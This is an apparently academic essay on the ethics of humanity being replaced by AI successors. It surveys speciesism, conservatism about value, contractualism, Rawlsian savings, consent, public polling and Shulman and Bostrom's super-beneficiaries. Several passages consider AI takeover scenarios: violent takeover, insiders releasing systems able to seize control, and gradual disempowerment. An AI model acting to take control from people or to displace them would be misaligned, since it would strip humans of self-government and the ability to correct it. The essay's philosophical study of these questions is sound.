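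Kagan (2016) reaches a similar conclusion in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, although he long found Singer's case against speciesism compelling. He now doubts that Singer has shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. He also argues that most of us aren't speciesists, because we really favour persons, whether or not they are human. For example, few people who watch a film about a friendly alien think it would be fine to kill him for his meat.

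Kagan adds that someone who isn't a person may still count for more because she could have been one. He calls this view modal personism, since philosophers use "modal" to describe what could have been the case. If a girl's brain was damaged at birth and she will never think more clearly than a dog, most of us still believe that her interests matter more than the dog's. On Kagan's view, her interests matter more because she could have become a person and the dog could not. He isn't confident that anyone can defend the view adequately, though he thinks it deserves consideration.

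Modal personism depends on who could have been a person, which its critics find hard to decide. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, argues that a plausible account of identity would greatly reduce the number of people the view covers. For example, if a girl had always lacked the parts of the brain that thought requires, a child born with those parts might have been somebody else. He also warns that extending the view to beings who still have the potential to become persons would have implausible implications for abortion and for some animals. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that Kagan has misconstrued his argument and that the parallel between speciesism and racism stands.

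Even if Kagan is right, his view isn't a reason to prefer humans to artificial persons. It could stop us from ranking the girl below a clever machine, and it would count against filling the world with machines that felt bliss but couldn't think about anything. It might also benefit some machines, because if engineers could easily have made a simple program into a person, perhaps the program could have been a person too, though it is unclear whether it would still have been the same program.

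### Keeping what we already have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. People of any politics can hold this attitude, and Cohen himself was a Marxist. He distinguishes valuing something as the particular thing it is from valuing it because of its relation to oneself. Pugh and his co-authors illustrate the first with the Great Pyramid, which we might refuse to demolish to make way for a more beautiful one, and the second with a shabby dining table, which a family might keep because a dead relative built it.

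Both attitudes can apply to humanity. Cohen thinks we have reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain kind of value, and a further reason because "they are us". He wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, such as envy, even if genetic engineering made it possible, because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. This answers Shiller, whose designers would leave out our faults. Cohen could agree that the new creatures would be better and still want to keep us.

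Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, uses money to explain what Cohen thinks is wrong with swapping valuable things. Suppose you pick up a $10 note that a stranger has dropped, and one of your own blows away and lands in his hand. Neither of you has anything to regret, because a banknote is only a means to other things. Cohen objects to treating a statue this way, as a mere container for beauty that we can discard when we find a better one. The total view seems to treat people similarly, as containers for well-being.

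But Nebel doubts that caring about a thing for its own sake always gives us a reason to keep it. We admire a sandcastle without having any reason to make it last forever. If you are enjoying a pleasant sensation and could have a slightly better one instead, you should take the better one.

His hardest cases concern things that have already changed. Suppose All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, had started admitting undergraduates and hosting children's parties, and had become a Christian rock label. Anyone with Cohen's outlook would want to reverse this. But if we have reason to preserve whatever valuable things now exist, we have some reason to keep the new All Souls and none to restore the old one. Similarly, once a valuable machine civilisation had replaced humanity, Cohen's principle would support preserving the machines and give no reason to undo the replacement, even though it could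 have given people a reason to prevent it.

Nebel himself proposes that we should conserve valuable things that can fare well or badly, out of concern for their good. This would protect living people, since it is bad for a person to be killed to make room for a happier one. It gives less support for preserving the human species, unless a species can also fare well or badly. If everyone alive chose to have no children and was content, it would be hard to say whose good we would be neglecting.

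In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) argues that we have reason to want our species to last because humanity as a whole has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. He contrasts this with wanting humanity to last in order to maximise the number of happy lives. He can therefore object to human extinction even though his defence of the procreation asymmetry denies that we have a reason to create people merely because they would be happy. Fanciullo explains that Frick compares humanity with wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. Similarly, we can want a rainforest to survive without wanting as many trees as possible.

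According to Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, some philosophers want humanity to continue because so many people could flourish in the future, while others, including Cohen and Frick, think humanity itself is worth conserving. The first group would have to support replacement if machines could flourish in greater numbers. For Cohen and Frick, a flourishing population of machines would not make up for the loss of humanity, just as a new cathedral wouldn't make up for a felled rainforest.

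Of the arguments so far, Frick's comes closest to supporting a duty to resist, but it mainly supports a duty to prevent extinction. A few thousand people on an island would keep the species going, and Shiller is willing to allow about that many. Frick seems to want more than this. The philosophy paper *‘Humanity’* describes his example of human generations that follow one another without knowing that any earlier one existed. Frick says that the species survives in this case but that much of what we mean by humanity is lost. It would also be lost if machines fed and housed people but kept them ignorant of their history. However, if a continuing culture is what matters, successionists may say that machines could continue it.

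### Our own lives and families

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, meaning changes that would take people far beyond current human abilities. He argues that some experiences and ways of living have value for members of one species but not another. A cat loses nothing by sleeping in the sun all day without friends, but a woman who gave up her friends to live that way would lose a great deal, even if the cat were happier than she was.

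On this view, a machine civilisation could be wonderful for machines even if humans have no reason to want it for themselves. That supports a preference, and probably permission to refuse. It doesn't support a duty to stop others, because Agar isn't claiming that human ways of living are best for everyone. The argument also doesn't cover every value, since agony would be bad for a cat or a machine as well as for us. It is weakest against Shiller, whose creatures fall in love and write novels. If their lives had everything we value in our own, Agar would have to show that love is worth less to us when the one who feels it is unlike us.

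Some AI researchers who oppose succession make a more personal version of the argument. You wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise your sister so that a kinder, cleverer and happier stranger could take her place, and you wouldn't feel obliged to prove that she was better than the stranger. People who argue this way often concede that defining value in terms of human bodies would be arbitrary, but they prefer their own kind, as they prefer their own families. Some of them would accept very gradual change, in which each generation loved and approved of the next, because nobody would be pushed aside.

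A preference isn't justified merely because it is natural. Evolution also gave us an urge to hurt our rivals, and we try to suppress it. But most people who think carefully about their love for their sisters want to keep it, while few want to keep their urge to hurt people.

A bigger difficulty is that you know your sister but will never meet most human beings. Nebel describes Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves being attached to it, and that we can be attached only to what we are acquainted with. This would explain why nobody can yet love an unbuilt machine as they love a sister, but it would also mean that nobody can yet love the people of the year 3000 that way. Similarly, a man who hopes very much for grandchildren but never has any hasn't lost anyone he loved.

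The family analogy is therefore strongest against violent takeover and forced sterilisation, which would take away people whom somebody already loves. It is weaker against a peaceful end to humanity in which people choose not to have children. It also doesn't justify making that choice for other people. My love for my sister gives you no reason to prefer her to yours. We can instead agree on a rule that lets each of us look after our own family, but that rule would also let a neighbour raise an artificial child, at least until so many people did so that human families could no longer live as they wished.

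### Racism and nationalism

Critics of partiality to humanity say it is no better than loyalty to one's own race. Williams thought the two differed because racists usually defend their preferences with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, while the thought that someone is a human being doesn't rest on any such claim. But a racist who gave no reasons would hardly be an improvement, so the lack of a supporting claim can't be what makes loyalty to humanity acceptable. Patrone (2013, *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*) sides with Williams against Savulescu and tries to explain why advocates of enhancement find Williams's position so misguided.

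Pugh and his co-authors look for a better way to separate good loyalties from bad ones. Suppose your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers are drowning on the other. Many people think it's permissible to save your brother instead of the strangers. But if the one person were a stranger of your own race, your shared race wouldn't justify letting the other two drown. The philosopher John Cottingham has proposed that a loyalty is acceptable if people need it to flourish. He says that, on the evidence we have, people flourish more when they give up partiality to their own race. But Pugh and his co-authors point out that this account would make racism acceptable if it happened to make people flourish.

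They suggest instead that a relationship must be valuable for its own sake, and that our shared history might make our relationship to other humans valuable in this way. Only humans share the part of history in which our ancestors developed the abilities that distinguish us from other animals. They call this a sketch and admit that if it fails, partiality to humanity might be on a par with racism and sexism.

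The sketch doesn't easily exclude other loyalties, because nations and ethnic groups also have shared histories. Some philosophers accept this and use shared history to defend a moderate nationalism. A Welsh speaker who wants Welsh to survive, and teaches it to his children when English would be more useful, isn't prejudiced against English speakers, though he would be if he wanted them to have worse hospitals.

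Racism is vile mainly because of what it does to people, such as denying them work, the vote or their lives. Partiality to humanity need not do this to anyone. A couple who want a human child instead of a machine, for example, do no such harm, because the machine hasn't been built. But someone who accepted that a machine was in agony, and cared less because it was a machine, would be making the same mistake as a racist.

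Loyalty to humanity can also encourage other prejudices. Patrick Deneen, responding to Williams, grants that the human prejudice has done some good by promoting human rights. But Deneen (2002), in *Finding humanity in movie aliens*, suspects we may be unable to separate it from less attractive prejudices, such as the belief that the universe is a resource for our benefit. Our treatment of farm animals suggests he has a point. This is a reason to limit what people may do out of loyalty, but not a reason to give up loyalty to humanity altogether, just as corruption isn't a reason to stop loving one's relatives.

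### A replacement a million times better

Suppose that a human future would be worth 1 unit and a machine future would be worth 1,000,000. If partiality means multiplying the value of whatever is ours by 100, the machine future is still worth 10,000 times as much. A larger multiplier wouldn't solve the problem, since a sufficiently valuable machine future would outweigh that too.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes Cohen's bias as non-absolute. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacing something valuable, though we should still mourn the loss, but he didn't say how large the gain must be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes a draft in which he asks readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour his conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. This leaves his argument vulnerable, because nobody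 can cite his principle to show that a million is too little.

Parents' partiality seems to make more sense as a permission to favor their children than as a large multiplier on their children's value. If someone offered a father a child a million times happier in exchange for his daughter, he would refuse without comparing the two children's happiness. He could accept that the other child would have a better life and still think that nobody had the right to ask him to give up his daughter.

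Such permissions may also have limits. If a father could save a million children from a plague only by giving up his daughter, many people would find it hard to say that he may refuse. But those children already exist and would die without his help, whereas the extra value in the machine future goes to beings who would otherwise never exist, so nobody dies if we decline to create them. People who reject the total view can therefore hold that humanity may refuse even a replacement a million times better. People who accept it see no important difference between saving a happy life and creating one, so they will think both refusals are selfish.

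Agar could ask what "a million times better" means. If some goods have value only for a particular species, no single scale can compare all of a machine's life with all of ours. But suffering is bad for any creature, and a machine future might contain far less of it, so he couldn't dismiss that part of the comparison.

### Once the machines exist

The case for partiality is weaker when the machines already exist and have lives to lose. Pugh and his co-authors suggest that we must first respond to what individuals are like in themselves, and that loyalty to humanity may count only after that. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom they quote, thinks that even if belonging to our species were valuable, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for one another.

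If that is right, partiality to humanity can do little more than break ties. Suppose we can save either ten people or ten machines, and all of them are persons with equally strong claims. We may save the people, but if there are eleven machines, we should save the machines. We allow much more partiality within families, where many people would let you save your brother instead of two strangers. Someone who thinks humanity is like a family could allow more than a tie-break, but would have to explain why a stranger on another continent is more like your brother than a machine that has lived in your house for twenty years is.

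Loyalty also excuses failing to help others more easily than it excuses harming them. You may throw the only lifebelt to your brother, but you may not pull it off a stranger who is already wearing it. Similarly, people could justifiably spend their own money on human hospitals before the comfort of machines, but they wouldn't be justified in switching off a conscious machine to get its electricity, or in keeping it as a slave because it wasn't human.

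If Williams's question entitles humans to side with humans, a conscious machine could ask the same question and side with machines. Neither could justifiably accuse the other of a mistake, and our loyalty to one another wouldn't protect us if the machines were stronger.

Agar considers a case in which people create beings with a higher moral status than their own. He thinks we should regard such beings as especially needy, because their needs would take precedence over ours. We have no obligation to create them, and if we don't, those needs never arise. The same reasoning applies to machines that would be our equals. People who want a human future can refuse to build them without wronging anyone, but once the machines exist, they have claims of their own.

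## What is owed to living people and to future humans

Someone who feels no loyalty to the human species can still object to what replacement would do to particular people. The people alive at the time would have the clearest complaints. Humans born later might have complaints too, and perhaps so might the dead, if we abandoned what they worked for.

### What the living could lose

Nearly everyone agrees that a takeover that killed people would wrong them, including most of those who think the world would be better without us. Taking a serious risk of killing people may wrong them too, even if nobody dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes an argument by the philosopher Catriona McKinnon that anyone who creates or speeds up a possible cause of extinction threatens the goods people need to live valuable lives, and so undermines human security.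 A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs her even if the chamber is empty. A company that built a system it thought had a one in ten chance of killing everyone would wrong eight billion people in the same way.

People could also lose power without losing their lives. An old woman in an excellent care home may still resent that the staff decide when she gets up and whom she sees. Citizens governed by a kindly AI could likewise resent that it decides their laws. Their complaint would be stronger in a democracy than in a dictatorship, where most people have little power to lose.

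Frustrated projects are harder to assess, because progress always frustrates somebody. When railways replaced canals, boatmen who had hoped to pass their trade on to their sons could no longer do so. They may have had a claim to some help, but not to stop the railways from being built. But their sons could still find other work. If machines did everything better, people might find that nothing they could do was useful to anyone, which would be a much more serious complaint than the boatmen's.

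The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to found a family. This rules out forced sterilisation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to demand that other people have children. A man who longs for grandchildren would be disappointed if his daughter and everyone else freely chose artificial children, but nobody would have violated his right. It would be different if his daughter wanted a baby but couldn't afford one because machines had taken so much of the work and land. Her legal freedom to have a child would then be worth little to her.

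### Contractualism and extinction

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the moral theory that best fits such complaints. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that allows it. To judge whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare what one person would lose if people followed the principle with what another would lose if they didn't. We never add up the losses of different people.

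In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer has nearly as much at stake as Jones.

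By the same reasoning, creating a trillion happy machines wouldn't justify killing one person to make room for them. That person could reject any principle that allowed the killing because she would lose her life, but if we never built the machines, none of them would exist to object.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because only those are about what happens to someone.

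So a violent takeover would be wrong, but a peaceful end to humanity would not, provided people freely chose to have no children and didn't suffer as a result. Many readers will find the second claim hard to accept. The reason for it is that if no one wanted children, humanity could continue only if somebody forced women to have them, and any of those women could reasonably reject a principle that allowed that.

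Her argument also removes a common successionist defence of replacement, that machines would keep reason and culture alive after we were gone. If the loss of civilisation gives no person grounds for complaint, its survival can't outweigh a person's complaint about being killed.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualism need not exclude the claims of people who would never be born. If they are right, contractualists have another reason to oppose extinction. This is less clearly a reason to oppose replacement, because unbuilt machines would presumably have claims too, and their claims might be stronger if they would have better lives than human children.

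### Why we need people after us

Psychological trauma isn't always a good objection to a principle. A bigot may be distressed when his neighbour marries someone of another race, but he can't reasonably reject a principle that allows the marriage. Distress at the end of humanity therefore counts as an objection only if people have good reason to feel it.

In "On Becoming Extinct" (2002), James Lenman asks why it should matter that our species, which will die out eventually, does so later rather than sooner. He finds this hard to answer from an impersonal and timeless point of view, especially if it doesn't matter how many human beings there are. He rejects the answer that an early end would spoil the story of human history, because he thinks history, unlike a novel, has no natural shape.

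Lenman thinks we do better to give up the timeless view and start from our own place in time. We have children, and we care about things we hope they will carry on, so this generation has reasons to want another one. The next generation will have similar reasons to want a successor, so no generation will be glad to be the last, even though the universe gains nothing if humanity lasts for another thousand years.

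In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on the "afterlife", by which he means the lives of other people on Earth after we die. He asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age but know that everyone else will die thirty days after you do. He thinks many of your activities would come to seem pointless. For example, you would have little reason to spend your career looking for a cure for cancer if nobody would be around to use it.

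In the first case, you might be grieving only for your family and friends, so Scheffler adds a second, in which everyone alive becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, and the people missing from the future are strangers. He thinks we would still despair. If he is right, much of the meaning of our lives depends on future people, though we usually think of them as depending on us.

Scheffler is guessing how people would feel, and he may exaggerate. Friends could still enjoy dinner together in an infertile world, and a nurse's work would matter to her patients as much as ever. But much else would lose its purpose, including most of science and politics and anything else that takes longer than a lifetime. This gives people now living a reasonable complaint against anyone who would make them the last generation. The complaint is strongest for the young, because people of ninety have already done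 most of what they were going to do.

### Artificial offspring as our afterlife

The complaint would be much weaker if machines could take the place of future people. The academic John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that they could. In the infertility case we mourn for strangers, so he infers that we want someone to share our values and continue our projects, whether or not they are genetically related to us. He thinks a suitable robot, like the android Data in *Star Trek*, could do this as well as a human being.

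Danaher thinks artificial offspring might have advantages over biological offspring. They wouldn't need air or water, so they could survive the death of the sun by travelling to other stars. They might be tireless in pursuing knowledge and less prone to weakness of will. People could also make them without pregnancy, whose burdens fall on women. But he argues for making them because they would give our lives more meaning now, not because we owe them existence or because the future would be happier with them in it.

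To show that we could care about such successors, he repeats the doomsday case with robots. In this version, the next generation consists entirely of beings like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them thirty days after your death. He expects you to be as dismayed as in the original case. Perhaps you would be, but this may show only that you don't want them to die, since we can be horrified by a massacre of people whose way of life means nothing to us.

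The infertility case is a better test. If there were no more babies, but engineers could build as many androids like Data as they wanted, some of the despair would probably lift. A mathematician could hope the androids would read her proofs, and a composer could hope they would play his quartets. The cancer researcher would be no better off, because androids don't get cancer. Nor would a baker who wants to pass on her recipes, or anyone whose main hope was to have a child.

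In response to a related worry, Danaher says that the important projects, such as knowledge, art and the relief of suffering, have little to do with our bodies. That may be true of the projects philosophers tend to write about. But much of ordinary life is about food, sport, health and bringing up children, and people who care most about those things would lose more than the composer would.

The androids might also not be conscious, in which case no one would be there to enjoy the quartets. Danaher says that we can only infer other people's consciousness from their behavior, and that we should judge androids the same way. But we have more evidence that a human child is conscious, because the child has the same kind of brain as we do and came into the world as we did. A machine might behave as we do only because it had learned to imitate us. The composer would have good reason to be disappointed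 if he found out that his audience felt nothing.

Even if Danaher can answer these objections, his argument supports only a narrow range of successors. He says it is very important that they not differ drastically from us, and that their abilities should be within the human range or slightly above it. Otherwise they might not care about our projects. This excludes the superintelligence that Sutton expects and Hanson's distant descendants, whose values we would dislike. Danaher also doesn't suggest that we stop having children. He would be happy for humans and artificial offspring to continue side by side, in which case the baker and the cancer researcher would have no complaint.

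### What Rawls says we should save

So far the complaints have come from people who are already alive. The best-known account of what we owe future people is John Rawls's just savings principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which sets how much each generation should save for the next.

Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. In this imaginary meeting, which he calls the original position, everyone belongs to the same generation but nobody knows which one. They might be poor farmers in an early society or the heirs of a rich one. In his later version, they must choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. If they chose to save nothing, their ancestors might have left them nothing, and if they chose to save very heavily, they might be the farmers, starving for the sake of wealthier descendants.

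According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result has two stages. While a society is still too poor to support just institutions, each generation must save so that later ones can have them. Once those institutions are secure, people must maintain them, but justice no longer requires wealth to keep growing. Rawls adds that each generation should leave its descendants at least the equivalent of what it received.

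This is far less demanding than Shiller's proposal. A generation that passes on fair courts, decent schools and working elections has done its duty, and it needn't give up anything more to make its successors' lives wonderful.

But Rawls doesn't say whether there must be a next generation. He mostly assumes that the number of future people is fixed. If the people in the original position were also choosing whether anyone would follow them, it would be unclear who should be included, since some of them might never exist. In her doctoral thesis, *What we owe to future people*, Finneron-Burns similarly finds no plausible way to choose the members of the original position that can deal with future people. She thinks Scanlon's theory does better, because it can include future people and avoid the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that an account based only on the rights of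 future people may give us no reason to prefer a future full of excellent lives to one with nobody in it.

Rawls's principle also doesn't require the next generation to be human. In *A Theory of Justice*, justice is owed to "moral persons", who can have a plan of life and a sense of justice. An artificial being with both abilities would seem to qualify, so a generation that had no children but left just institutions to such beings might have fully satisfied the principle.

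The principle is much more useful to critics of replacement if we assume that some human children will be born. Those children are owed working institutions as much as anyone. If their parents could vote a government out, but the children grow up in a country where AI systems make every important decision and nobody can remove those systems, the parents have handed on less than they received, even if the children are much richer. In Rawls's theory, a higher income doesn't make up for the loss of political liberty, at least in a society that is already able to maintain just institutions.

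### Claims of the dead

Some philosophers argue that letting humanity end would wrong earlier generations who made sacrifices for their descendants, because those sacrifices would then have achieved less. For example, people planted forests they would not live to see grown and fought wars so that their grandchildren could be free. We might betray a woman who died in a resistance movement by letting humanity end, even though she can no longer be harmed in any ordinary way.

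Finneron-Burns criticised this argument in a 2022 paper, "Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness", partly because it is unclear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If the resistance fighter wanted her country to be free, and it was free for eighty years, then her grandchildren had the benefit she wanted for them. It seems odd to say that she died for nothing because the human race ended five centuries later.

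The dead also wanted incompatible things. Crusaders died for causes most of us reject, and slave owners hoped to leave their plantations to their sons. If we had to continue the work of everyone who ever made a sacrifice, we would have no time for our own, and some of that work would be evil.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more modest duty to respect the valuable things our predecessors left us and the projects of people now living. We therefore shouldn't wilfully destroy the practices that make long-term projects possible. We owe this to past and present people, even though future people benefit from it. Under this duty, it would be wrong to burn the libraries but acceptable to close a monastery that no longer had any monks.

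Replacement by machines would respect some of these legacies better than extinction would. If an astronomer spent forty years recording the positions of stars, a machine that used her records would continue her work, and she might have been delighted. But the resistance fighter wanted her people to govern themselves, and a machine can't do that for them. What we owe the dead therefore depends on what they were trying to do, and we can't use their claims to settle whether humanity should be replaced.

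### Whether a few can decide for everyone

A doctor who is certain that an operation would help you still needs your permission. By that standard, a few companies have no right to decide that machines should replace humanity, even if they are right that this would make the world better.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion essay, argues that this is a real danger. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think machines would be morally better than us, and roughly one in twenty because they think machines would be fitter to survive. These estimates are Critch's impressions, and they match unsourced figures that circulate online. The essay warns that if the public voted to keep humans in control, some utilitarians in AI companies might still release systems capable of taking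 over. It concedes that perhaps none of the influential people it discusses would endorse extinction, and some of its evidence about them consists of marriages and a shared house, which reveal little about what anyone would do.

It also suggests that the government might block utilitarian "insider threats" within AI companies. That would mean judging employees by their moral philosophy, which a free country should be reluctant to do. A law could instead forbid all companies, whatever their employees believe, from releasing a system that might take control from people. Such a law would also cover companies whose managers care only about money.

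Inventors have often changed other people's lives without asking. Most countries adopted the car without a referendum, and cars have killed millions of people. But countries could introduce speed limits and driving tests once they saw the harm cars did, and a city can still close a street to traffic. If we handed the world to machines more powerful than ourselves, there might be no one able to correct that decision.

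### Whether a majority could decide

A vote would be fairer than a decision by a few companies, but there are things a majority may not do. If 60% of people voted to kill or sterilise the other 40%, the vote wouldn't make it right. On a contractualist view, this is because each victim could reject a principle that allowed it, however many people were on the other side.

Suppose instead that the majority wanted to hand over political power permanently, without hurting anyone. Voters delegate power all the time, for example to central banks and judges, but they can take it back. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A permanent handover would destroy a whole electorate's political freedom in the same way, and would also bind those who had voted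 against it and children too young to vote.

Requiring everyone to agree would be too strict a rule for every use of AI, since one person could then stop a hospital from buying a scanner. It is more reasonable for a step that nobody can undo. Waiting leaves later generations free to decide whether to hand over power, while handing it over now would take that choice away from them. But if a superintelligent AI would have cured a disease, patients who die of it while we wait have a serious complaint. Still, they need the cure, and it isn't obvious that anyone has to give up self-government to get it.

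Future humans would have as much at stake as anyone, but they can't vote. Some theorists have proposed trustees or public offices to speak for them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. A trustee for children born in 2100 could reasonably agree to let AI run the power grid for ten years, but it is harder to imagine her agreeing that they should never have a say in anything.

### What people think about extinction and AI

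If a majority were allowed to decide whether AI should replace humanity, public opinion would matter. The most careful experiments on attitudes to human extinction predate today's chatbots and don't mention AI successors. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would.

They then asked how extinction compares with other disasters. They randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups, one of which ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people in that group ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Those who chose the second difference found extinction uniquely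 bad, since for them the last 20% of deaths mattered more than the first 80%.

The other groups answered similar questions about altered scenarios. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share of each group who found the total loss uniquely bad, counting only people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Scenario | British sample | US sample |
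|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People lose the ability to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but if any survive, humanity will go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

In the American sample, the result for infertility was too close to the result for deaths to rule out chance. The other increases were statistically significant in both countries.

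When people read about mass death, most seem to think first of the victims, much as a contractualist would. Many give more weight to the lost future once someone points it out, especially if it would have been a happy one. But the experiment doesn't show whether they would value the long and happy future that supporters of replacement promise, because the participants in the last group read about a happy future for humans. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so they may have cared about the happiness, the culture or the humans. To find out which, researchers would have to add an outcome in which humans disappear and happy machines preserve their culture.

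Surveys about AI have mostly asked about things other than whether it should replace humanity. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on surveys of 3,500 Americans in total, conducted in 2021 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 69% supported banning sentient AI and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. People who want such systems banned are unlikely to want to be replaced by them, though some may object more to the danger than to the idea of AI succeeding humanity.

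People disagree even about protecting sentient AI. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 43% of 765 members of the US public favoured protections for AI with subjective experience and 32% opposed them, while 91% favoured protections for animals.

More recent polls have measured fear. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, 69% were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. That October, a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults found that most expected AI to destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. But none of these surveys asked whether people would be content to leave the world to an AI wiser and happier than they were. Their answers might depend a great deal on whether the question mentioned their children.

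### Drifting into powerlessness

People may never get to vote on whether AI should replace them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because these systems couldn't run without people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems could fill these roles, strikes and votes would have less force, and those in charge would have less reason to care what people wanted.

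The paper also predicts that losses in one area will cause losses in another. A company that no longer needs human workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it. A government that gets most of its revenue from such companies will be inclined to listen to them, and AI-written news and entertainment could persuade voters that all this is for the best.

People can choose each step towards an outcome without agreeing to the outcome itself, because choices that are voluntary one by one can lead to a result that nobody wants. Suppose ten firms are deciding whether to replace their staff with AI. Each firm that does so gains 10 units, but customers then have less to spend, which costs every firm 2 units, including the one that made the change. Each firm is therefore 8 units better off if it replaces its staff, whatever the others do. But if all ten do it, each gains 10 units and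 loses 20, so all of them would have voted against the outcome.

A defender of drift could say that people tacitly consent by continuing to use the systems. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume answered that we might as well say that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he would drown if he jumped off. A patient who uses an AI doctor because her town has no human doctors left is in much the same position. It would be absurd to infer from her agreement to a diagnosis that she has agreed to the end of human self-government.

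Nobody consented to the Industrial Revolution, but few people would call the modern world illegitimate for that reason. Most of us were born under laws we never chose. We can accept them as long as we can change them, as nineteenth-century workers did when they won the vote and shorter hours. They succeeded largely because factories couldn't run without them. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, people who wanted to reverse a drift into powerlessness wouldn't have that advantage.

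Whether people can still refuse AI control without unbearable harm matters more than whether they agreed to it at the start. A country could test this by checking whether its hospitals, courts and food supply would keep working if it switched the AI systems off. If they wouldn't, its citizens might still have the right to vote to take back control, but doing so would cause a famine.

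## Fair shares between humans and AIs

Conscious machines could have good lives without replacing humanity. They could live beside us, with each group getting a fair share of the world's energy, land and political power. But it is hard to say what would be fair if the machines got a thousand times as much out of every resource as we did, or if their number could double overnight.

### The utility monster

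In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from whatever we give up than we lose. Suppose a loaf of bread would give a hungry man 10 units of well-being and a monster 1,000. On the total view, the monster should get the loaf, and the next one too. It should also get to eat the man if that would give it more well-being than he would have in the rest of his life. Nozick thought this conclusion was unacceptable and an embarrassment for utilitarians.

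*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that AI could create utility monsters. It calls them super-beneficiaries, because "monster" seems an insulting name for someone who happens to have great needs or a wonderful life.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which a digital mind might get more well-being than a human from the same resources. Computer hardware will probably become much cheaper to run than a human body, and a mind in a virtual world doesn't need a real house or car. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware might also let a mind experience thousands of years in one calendar year, though it is debatable whether time that only feels longer is worth more.

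Digital minds might also feel stronger pleasure than we can. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers could give digital minds pleasures as strong as those pains.

If well-being consists in getting what you want, a super-beneficiary would be even easier to build. Its designers could give it a single wish, such as that at least fourteen stars exist, which would stay satisfied for billions of years without using any resources. It is hard to believe that this would make its life better than a happy human's, so the example may be more useful for showing what is wrong with that theory of well-being than for working out what we would owe the machine.

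The list also includes the ease of copying software, which would let digital minds outnumber us quickly. A commentary on an effective altruism forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses one being who benefits more than a human with many beings who outweigh humans by their numbers. If ten thousand AI systems each need about as much as you do, none of them is a utility monster, and together they have the ordinary claims of a large population. Someone who, like Scanlon, refuses to add up the gains of separate individuals could deny that the AIs' numbers outweigh human claims, but would still need an answer to a single AI with far more at stake than any human.

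### A small share of a much richer world

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving the AIs everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that from an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If total wealth grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what humanity owns today. Since each side would give up so little, and nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, they recommend aiming for such a compromise.

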